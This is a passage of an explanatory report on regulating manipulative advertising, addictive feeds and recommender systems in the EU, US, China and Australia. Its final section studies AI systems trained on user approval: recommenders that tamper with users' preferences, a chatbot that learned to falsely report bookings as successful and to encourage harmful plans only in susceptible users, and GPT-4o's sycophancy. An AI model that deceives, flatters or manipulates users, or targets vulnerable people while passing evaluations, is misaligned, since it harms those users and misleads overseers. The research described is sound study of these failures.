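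The requirement of significant harm excludes most advertising. The Commission considers factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects, but it says the effect on individuals must always be significant. If an AI system manipulated ten million people into wasting €5 each, they would lose €50 million between them, but probably none would have suffered significant harm. The FTC could count the same losses as a substantial injury.

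Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. The regulator doesn't have to show that the victims' ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the law assumes that these groups are less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include a game that studies each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, and a system that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes. The rule doesn't cover biases that nearly all humans share, since they aren't due to belonging to any of these groups.

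### An honest advertisement that uses a strong bias

Suppose a company advertises running shoes to adults. The advertisement features a striking face, which software chose because it got the most clicks, and a famous athlete whom the company has openly paid. It also announces a sale that ends on Sunday, and everything in it is true.

| Rule | Why the advertisement is probably lawful |
|---|---|
| Subliminal bans | Viewers can see everything in it |
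| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | It is truthful and puts no undue pressure on anyone |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 28 | It uses no sensitive data and isn't aimed at minors |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The interface hides and obstructs nothing |
| FTC Act | It misleads no one, and people can easily avoid buying shoes |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Buying a pair of shoes is not a significant harm |

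The directive's general test is the rule most likely to cover advertising that uses evolved biases, now that the Court of Justice accepts that biases can distort an average consumer's choices. But an authority would also have to prove that the company fell below the standard of honest traders, who routinely use faces and athletes in their advertising. The directive's introduction says that it does not affect "accepted advertising and marketing practices" that influence people without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The AI Act's introduction similarly protects common and legitimate advertising.

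Some of the rules restrict honest advertisements. A truthful advertisement for doughnuts can't appear on British television at teatime, and a platform can't use a child's profile to select an advertisement for a bicycle, even an accurate one. These rules apply because of the product, the audience or the data, whether or not the advertisement uses an evolved bias.

### Free speech and paternalism

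A law against exploiting biases in general would have to overcome protections for free speech. Under a 1980 Supreme Court decision, *Central Hudson*, a government in the United States that restricts truthful advertising for a lawful product must show a substantial interest, and that the restriction directly advances this interest and is no broader than necessary. A government would struggle to meet the second requirement with most of the evidence on evolved biases, because ads that attract attention often fail to increase sales. Such a law would also be vague. Charities show the faces of hungry children and health campaigns use fear, so officials would have to decide which uses of a bias were acceptable.

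This objection is much weaker against the narrower rules. American law doesn't protect misleading advertising, and requiring a simple way to cancel a subscription barely restricts what a company can say. Courts elsewhere have also accepted limits on truthful advertising to children. Quebec has banned commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1989. The court agreed that the ban limited free expression but found the limit justified because advertising can easily manipulate young children.

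Another concern is paternalism, because even a law that doesn't restrict speech could override adults' own judgement. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to children, including advertisements for sugary food. The Washington Post called the agency a "national nanny", and in 1980 Congress barred it from using unfairness as a basis for rules on children's advertising. Critics of paternalism add that officials have biases too and don't suffer the consequences of a bad rule.

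In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a compromise called asymmetric paternalism, which favours rules that help people who make mistakes a great deal and cost everyone else little. In a simplified version, a rule is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C + I

where p is the share of people who would otherwise make a mistake, B is what each of them gains, C is what the rule costs each of the others, and I is the cost per person of running it. Suppose the seven-day wait in the Compass Banca case would save one borrower in ten €200 of unwanted insurance and cost each of the others €5 in inconvenience. The gain is €20 per borrower and the inconvenience €4.50, so the wait is worthwhile if it costs less than €15.50 per borrower to run.

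Requiring an easy way to cancel clearly passes this test, because it takes nothing away from satisfied subscribers. A ban on attractive faces in advertising would probably fail, since viewers may enjoy them and few seem to buy anything they regret as a result. Britain's restrictions on food advertising are harder to judge, because adults lose some advertising they might have liked and the benefit depends on how much less children eat.

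## Laws and lawsuits on addictive design and recommendation

An advertiser can usually exploit a strong bias lawfully if the advertisement is honest. Companies that run feeds had similar freedom until recently, because a feed can be hard to stop using even when the company deceives no one. Regulators in Europe and plaintiffs in the United States now want to hold companies responsible for the design itself. By early December 2026, the plaintiffs had won a jury verdict and a very large settlement. In Europe, the main cases were still open and two proposals on addictive design had not yet become law.

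### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act does not use the term "addictive design" (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, *Addictive design on online platforms*). The European Commission addresses such design mainly through Articles 34 and 35, which apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design of their services, including their recommender systems. The risks include foreseeable harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

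The Commission can therefore win by showing either that a company assessed a risk badly or that it did too little about it. It doesn't have to prove that infinite scroll made a particular person ill, or that anybody has a recognised disorder. This makes enforcement possible even though few experiments have tested single features. The disadvantage is that the Act doesn't specify which features a company may use. For services open to minors, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) notes that the suggested measures include turning off, by default, features that can contribute to excessive use, but the guidelines are not binding.

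One case about addictive design has already ended. In 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU. It also promised not to bring them back, which the Commission made legally binding in August 2024. TikTok could give up the rewards easily because its main app did not depend on them. According to the DSA Observatory, the Commission has since opened a similar case against the online retailer Shein, partly over points for user activity.

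### Infinite scroll and autoplay

On 6 February 2026, after an investigation of almost two years, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against the infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender in TikTok's main app. According to EUbusiness, the main legal charge was that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users, including minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission had examined TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, reviewed research and interviewed experts.

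The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, change its recommender, and introduce effective screen breaks, including at night. Negreiro and Anaç add that optional controls might not be enough and that TikTok might have to restructure the core of the app. TikTok rejected the findings outright. It has the right to inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing. The Commission must consult a board of national regulators before deciding.

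In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion. TikTok does not publish its turnover, but Negreiro and Anaç estimate it at more than €30 billion, which implies a maximum fine of at least €1.8 billion.

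"By default" is an important part of the demand on Meta, because users who like infinite scroll could turn it back on and would lose little. The number who turned it back on would also be useful evidence of how many people wanted it enough to change a setting.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The Commission went further on 6 November 2026 by issuing preliminary findings about how TikTok's "For You" feed chooses videos. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes this as potentially harmful when the endless repetition involves sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action against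 an engagement-based recommender before.

Investigators excluded videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's rules. They looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day", where hundreds of videos in a row may be harmful even if one is not. A law on content would have trouble addressing this kind of harm, because it doesn't come from any single video.

An invented example shows how a small difference in attention can fill a feed. Suppose one video in twenty is about sadness, and all videos are the same length. A teenager watches 60 percent of each sad video on average and 40 percent of each of the others. After each session, the recommender gives each type of video a share of the feed in proportion to the viewing time it received. If s is the current share of sad videos, the next share is

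s′ = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

so the ratio of sad videos to others grows by half each time (0.6/0.4 = 1.5). It starts at 1 to 19. After eight sessions sad videos make up 57 percent of the feed, and after twelve they make up 87 percent, although the teenager's taste has not changed.

The example also shows why a user's attempts to escape might fail. If tapping "not interested" halves the ratio once, the next two sessions multiply it by 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), which more than restores it. Refreshing the feed returns the ratio to 1 to 19, and then it starts growing again. The Commission reported that in the real app, too, refreshing helped only briefly and "not interested" stopped working after a while. It also found that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are supposed to add variety, were ineffective. In the example, if one tap instead made the recommender halve the ratio after every session,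 the ratio would shrink by a quarter each time (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

The Commission wants TikTok to make a change of this kind by basing recommendations on what users say they want rather than on implicit signals such as viewing time. The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues gives some support for this, because the tweets people said they wanted made them happier than the ones Twitter's algorithm ranked first. But a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting. Stated preferences are a poor safeguard when what someone wants, even on reflection, is part of the problem, so a platform would still need some limit on repetition.

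TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Investigators used internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists and psychiatrists. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the investigators are keeping some testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. Officials acknowledged that other platforms create rabbit holes too, but would not discuss cases beyond TikTok.

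TikTok may have better evidence than the Commission. Martin describes a Bloomberg report about an internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10 percent of users, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't establish that the videos caused his death. Comparing a group this large with other users could show whether the changes reduced exposure, and perhaps whether they affected how long people used the app.

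All three findings are preliminary, so no company has yet had to change its feed or pay a fine because of them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Authorities have to show that an unfair practice affects a "transactional decision". Under the proposal, continuing to use a service would count as such a decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which describes this as writing an existing interpretation of the directive into the law. A feed that manipulates people into watching for another hour could then break consumer law even if they spend nothing.

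Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the new ban would cover any trader with an online interface, including a shop's own website. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would close the gap in Article 25. A blacklist would also forbid ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including fake notifications, complicated ways of refusing an offer and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to it without a new act of Parliament.

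The proposal is less strict about addictive features. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use, but it mostly requires that users be able to turn them off. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives more detail from a draft. Adults would be able to turn off autoplay, streak rewards and notifications unrelated to their own activity, as well as features through which an AI system simulates a human relationship to keep them talking. The draft did not forbid such AI, so a person who wanted a chatbot to behave like a friend could leave the feature on.

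For widespread breaches across the EU, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4 percent of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as a short time to redesign so many interfaces. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text and may change any of this.

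The proposal would do less about personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on such advertising, but the published text would restrict only targeting based on minors' profiles or on sensitive data, much as the Digital Services Act already does for platforms.

### Stricter rules for minors

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would forbid some of the features that the Digital Fairness Act would let adults turn off. Fernandes and Palumbo note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create rights and duties.

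| | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | KIDS Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Consumers, including adults | Users whom the platform has not established to be over 18 |
| What makes a feature addictive | It can encourage compulsive or excessive use | Companies intend it to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, or it is likely to |
| Examples | Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks, some interactions with AI | Autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, loss of benefits for staying away |
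| Main duty | Let users turn the feature off | Do not design or run the service that way |

The two definitions are nearly the same, and both depend on "compulsive or excessive use". Neither includes Allcott and colleagues' suggested test of whether people choosing in advance would rather not have the feature. That test is easier to apply to adults than to children, because a law for children does not have to accept a child's choice. The larger difference is in what companies must do. Platforms would have to work without the feature for teenagers, while adults would have to find a setting to avoid it.

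Article 10 of the KIDS Act would require recommenders to give "primary weight" to minors' explicitly stated preferences and to turn off recommendations based on implicit engagement signals by default (Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*). Companies could not use personal data from outside the service and would have to measure quality, safety and mental health when evaluating their recommenders. Officials told Martin and other reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the limits on engagement signals.

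The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports that MEPs had already called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors. The Commission's version is milder because default settings can be changed. Removing viewing time from the ranking would still leave some distortion, because likes, though deliberate, reflect people's politics more strongly than their reading choices do.

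The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* adds age limits for services that pose a risk to minors. A service counts as risky if it has any of five features, such as livestreaming to an open audience or recommendations based on profiling, so most large social platforms would qualify. The proposal says that a single age for the whole EU would replace differing national rules.

| Age | Access to a risky social media or video-sharing service |
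|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account; parents may admit a child to a video service made for young children |
| 13 and 14 | A limited account that a parent sets up, for at most one hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with the rules on design and recommendation |

Platforms would have six months from the date the rules apply to establish whether existing users are under 15, and would have to disable accounts whose holders' ages they can't establish. Adults would therefore also have to prove their age or lose their accounts. Like the Digital Fairness Act, the proposal needs the support of Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

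### Too much regulation or too little

Patrick Grady of ITIF objects that the use of books and television could also be called "excessive", and says the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement. He expects rules written this way to be enforced arbitrarily, and accuses officials of "cosplaying product managers".

A law that forbids "excessive" use without saying how much is excessive risks arbitrary enforcement. The risk is smaller when a law requires an off switch, because a regulator can check whether autoplay has one without deciding whether anybody is addicted. Grady's objection is therefore stronger against the KIDS Act's ban, which requires a company to predict which designs are "likely" to encourage excessive use. The listed examples help, but they leave it unclear whether the ban covers designs that aren't listed.

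European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, has the opposite complaint. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, its policy adviser, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), welcomes the blacklist but thinks the off switch leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission had considered turning off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

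Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to hide the switches in confusing menus, as many did with the option to refuse cookies, until frustrated users blame the law. The concern has some basis. The Digital Services Act already entitles users to choose a feed without profiling, but in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam had to order Meta to give Dutch users a direct and lasting way to do so, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled feed. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban designs that undermine compliance with its rules on digital fairness, which might prevent the worst cases.

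She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure covers only people who chose to respond and who supported action, so it doesn't measure public opinion.

Her argument about defaults is better supported by people's behavior, since most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had kept X's default feed. Suppose turning off autoplay saves a user 20 minutes a day. If autoplay starts on and 10 percent of users find the switch, the average saving is 2 minutes. If it starts off and 30 percent turn it back on, the average saving is 14 minutes. An off switch could do better than this example suggests if the heaviest users are the most likely to find it. But they are also the most likely to turn autoplay back on in a weak moment, and an ordinary switch lets them do so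 immediately, whereas changes to the time limits that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested took effect the next day.

The Commission estimates that the whole Digital Fairness Act would save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or about €8.8 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Counting lost time as well raises the estimated yearly benefit to €13.7 billion, so roughly €5 billion of it comes from time. Companies would face an estimated €678 million a year in continuing costs, about a twentieth of the benefit. These figures cover subscriptions, games and much else, so they can't show whether an off switch is worthwhile. The estimate for time also depends on how much of people's viewing is unwanted, which is disputed.

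### The Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement

In the United States, courts have so far done more about addictive design than Congress has. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies. The first personal injury case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles in early 2026, concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and that her use had led to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. According to 张, jurors heard testimony that she had sometimes spent 16 hours a day on social media, and her lawyers showed them an internal Meta discussion from 2015 about retaining young users. TikTok settled before the trial.

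Unlike Articles 34 and 35, a negligence claim requires proof that the defendant's carelessness contributed to the plaintiff's harm. K.G.M. had to persuade the jury that carelessness by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her illness. The defence pointed to other causes, including difficulties at home. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent.

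Meta's $4.2 million share equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 turnover. The verdict matters more as a sign of what other juries might do, though a finding about one heavy user is weak evidence about the average user. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal on the grounds that YouTube is a streaming platform and not a social media site. An appeal could also test whether the law allowed the case.

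In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 US states, agreeing to pay $17 billion and accept terms on the design of its services. The sum is about a month of Meta's revenue and exceeds the maximum fine it faces in the European case on Facebook and Instagram. Four states, including California and Colorado, had accused Meta of deliberately making its apps addictive to minors and demanded $1.4 trillion, according to 张. Terms on design can change a product sooner than a damages award, because a company that only pays damages can keep the feature and treat the payments as a cost. But a settlement binds only those who sign it and gives other courts no ruling on which designs are unlawful.

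### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Companies' most important defence in such cases is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not the platform. Companies argue that choosing which posts to show, in what order and for how long, is publishing, so Section 230 also covers a feed's design.

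Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the product, not the posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted this argument in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast. Snap made the filter itself, and the claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

Feeds are harder to separate from their content, because infinite scroll without any posts would hold nobody's attention. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who oversees many of the addiction cases, considered each alleged defect separately. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote engagement. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, missing tools for limiting one's own time and obstacles to deleting an account. But Carolyn Kuhl, the state judge in K.G.M.'s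 case, let the jury consider features such as infinite scroll, which is one reason the appeal matters.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives companies a second defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed by its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court expressly did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Real feeds use both content standards and user behaviour. X, for example, ranks posts mostly by predicting what users will do, but it also sets penalties and removes posts that break its rules.

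The two defences are in tension, because companies argue under Section 230 that the recommended content is somebody else's speech and under the First Amendment that the recommendation is their own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge", a federal appeals court concluded that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them. Companies reply that an editor's choices can be the editor's own expression and still be part of publishing other people's work, and that Congress meant to protect those choices. Other appeals courts have continued to apply Section 230 to recommendations, and the Supreme Court left the question undecided in 2023.

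### State laws on addictive feeds

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define a feed as addictive, with some exceptions, if it recommends or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow, for example in chronological order, and can search for what they want.

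This definition avoids Grady's objection, since books and broadcast television don't select their content for each viewer. It also means the state doesn't have to prove that anybody uses the app compulsively. But it covers a feed that shows a child a few good football videos based on the child's interest in the sport, while leaving out a chronological feed with infinite scroll. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram are fairly good evidence that personalised ranking keeps people on a platform, though the participants were adults.

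NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged the California law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the feed rules as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works. The court did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because it restricted what platforms could tell their users. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completed the detailed rules.

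### China and Australia

China has regulated recommenders directly since March 2022. Its rules forbid companies to use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let people turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the labels the system uses to describe them. This is close to what the Commission now wants from TikTok. But the same rules require recommenders to promote "mainstream values", which gives the government control over what people see. Authorities elsewhere with the power to decide that a feed is unhealthy could also use it to control what people see, a risk that American courts try to limit through the First Amendment.

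Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. A 16-year-old gets the same infinite scroll as an adult, so the law delays exposure to the design without changing it. However, it removes a whole year group at once, which addresses the fear of missing out that keeps many students on TikTok better than one person quitting alone would. France's parliament passed a similar limit at 15 in July 2026, but 张 reports that the country's Constitutional Council stopped it over free expression, privacy and the method of checking ages.

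### Whether mandated changes reduce use

Few studies have measured how people's use changes after a government intervenes. The largest concerns a 2019 Chinese rule that limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play from Chinese accounts before and after the rule and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. If anything, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week afterwards.

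The study's data did not identify players' ages, so a rise in play among adults could have hidden a fall among children. The data also covered only games built with one company's software. Still, a large fall in children's play might have been visible in the data. Children may have borrowed their parents' accounts, or many companies may not have enforced the limit. The study did not test the stricter limit China set in 2021, which allows children to play for only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

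In its first figures, the Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. This shows that companies acted, but not whether children use the platforms less, since one child may have had several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age or watched without logging in. Time-use surveys or data from children's phones would measure their use better.

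Most evidence on the features themselves still comes from volunteers, such as the Netflix users who watched less after turning off autoplay. Volunteers may be more willing to change than people whose app changes without their asking. A regulator could avoid this problem by having a platform introduce a required change for a random half of its users a few months before the rest.

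## Do systems trained on user approval learn to manipulate?

Most recommenders choose among existing posts and videos, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person and can adjust the next one to that person's reaction. Companies first train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, or reward. Some rewards come from checking whether an answer is right, and others come from people's approval, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

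Users give a thumbs-up deliberately, but it is still a proxy for a good answer, because they may give it to one that is correct or one that merely flatters them. If flattery reliably earns approval, training will produce more of it. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

People disagree about how closely this resembles the problem with feeds. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, expects chatbots to repeat that problem. OpenAI's first advertisements reminded him of how Google and Facebook started out, and he thinks the business will eventually "make Instagram look tame". Others think chatbots could be worse than feeds because people tell them about their illnesses and marriages, which gives a chatbot more personal information to use, and because it can reply when someone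 tries to leave.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the case that chatbots are different. The company says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that its long-term focus is on products people value enough to pay for. Subscribers can cancel, and rival chatbots are easy to try. Many people also use chatbots for work they can check, such as code, where they can notice a wrong answer even if it flatters them. That last defence is much weaker for advice about a quarrel, where the user may never find out that the answer was bad.

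### When it pays to change the user

Researchers worked out the basic incentive for recommenders before chatbots were popular. Suppose a user has preferences uₜ at time t, and the system shows item aₜ. The user's response is worth r(uₜ, aₜ) to the system, and seeing the item may also change the user's preferences to uₜ₊₁. A system trained for long-term engagement tries to maximise the expected total

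r(u₁, a₁) + r(u₂, a₂) + … + r(u_T, a_T)

A recommender system can raise total engagement by choosing items that suit the user or items that make the user easier to engage, and nothing in the formula favours the first method.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second method user tampering. In their cause-and-effect diagram of a typical recommender, one way for the system to increase its reward is to change the user's preferences. They then simulated a simple media service. A standard learning algorithm, which finds by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run, learned to recommend items that shifted the simulated users' preferences.

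To illustrate when a system gains by changing a user's taste, suppose it has ten rounds with the user and can either serve their present taste or use three rounds to change it.

| | Serve the present taste | Change the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval, rounds 1 to 3 | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of approval, rounds 4 to 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Expected approvals | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Expected approvals if the taste had not changed | 5.0 | 2.3 |

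The last figure assumes that the user's original taste would have approved of the later items only 20 percent of the time. A system that optimizes only for the next response will never start changing the user's taste, because 30 percent approval is less than 50. Over six rounds, the two methods get 3 approvals each, and beyond six, changing the taste gets more. Systems that plan further ahead therefore have a stronger incentive to tamper with the user's taste.

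*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed estimating such shifts before a company releases a recommender, and penalising the unwanted ones during training. The method scores recommendations partly by the user's initial preferences, and partly by those the user would have developed if the items had been chosen at random. If the system in the example gave equal weight to the user's changed and original tastes, changing the taste would score (5.8 + 2.3)/2 = 4.05, while serving the present taste would score 5. In simulations, the penalised systems kept users' preferences significantly closer to these two baselines.

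It is hard to decide which shifts in preference are unwanted. Someone who learns to like opera has also changed, and a system that kept catering to their old taste would serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for human preferences. Both their work and Evans and Kasirzadeh's used simulated users, so the results show that the incentive exists and that an algorithm can find it, but not that a real feed has done so.

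Chatbot training often scores one reply at a time. This doesn't reward a system for changing what a user will like next month, but it can still reward replies that win undeserved approval.

### Singling out the users who can be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user approval teaches a chatbot to manipulate. They used Llama 3, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

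Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

Real people often value difficult advice, so Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users independent-minded and gave the rest backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the therapy chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

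Such a small minority is enough because the chatbot can give different people different replies. Suppose 60 percent of all users approve of sound advice, while 90 percent of susceptible users and 10 percent of the others approve of harmful encouragement.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 60.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2 percent only | 60.6% |

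The targeted policy scores only slightly higher on average, so a company watching the average would hardly notice. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no susceptible user. In the actual experiment, public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2 percent of users.

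The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve scores on the public tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which the filtering model was less likely to catch.

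A simulation can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, which is the number that matters most here. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the set-up was artificial. In one setting, users who followed bad advice always had a good experience, and so gave good ratings. The results held for a larger model from another family, but training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether planning ahead makes the problem worse.

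In the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval for their answers, without asking them to mislead, then gave real people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The trained models were no better at the tasks than the original models, but evaluators accepted their incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions on long passages and 18 for programming problems. The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only what fooled people in general. A chatbot that has information about its user could tailor its answers to that person.

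### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case involving ordinary users began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In an account of what went wrong, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, it said, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well on the standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy.

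This case fits the theory well, because the model became flattering after it was trained on approval from real users. It isn't a clean experiment, since OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users also disagreed with their own ratings, approving of pleasant replies they saw one at a time but finding the same behaviour ridiculous once they compared examples.

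The training method that produced the flattery can also reduce it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, cites OpenAI's documentation of a later training reward designed to reduce sycophancy. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

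Many users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI quickly gave subscribers the old model back. This complicates the argument that subscriptions protect people, because subscribers who miss a flattering model can cancel.

### What agreeable advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects users. The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, thousands of requests for advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

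Overall, they report, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points across the three sets of questions, which would be larger than a 49 percent relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. However, the rate counts only replies that clearly took a side, which the typical model did on only about 885 of the 3,027 general requests.

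The experiments on people are more important. In one, 800 American adults each discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to affirm what the person had done or to disapprove of it. In two others, 1,605 people read one reply about an imagined conflict.

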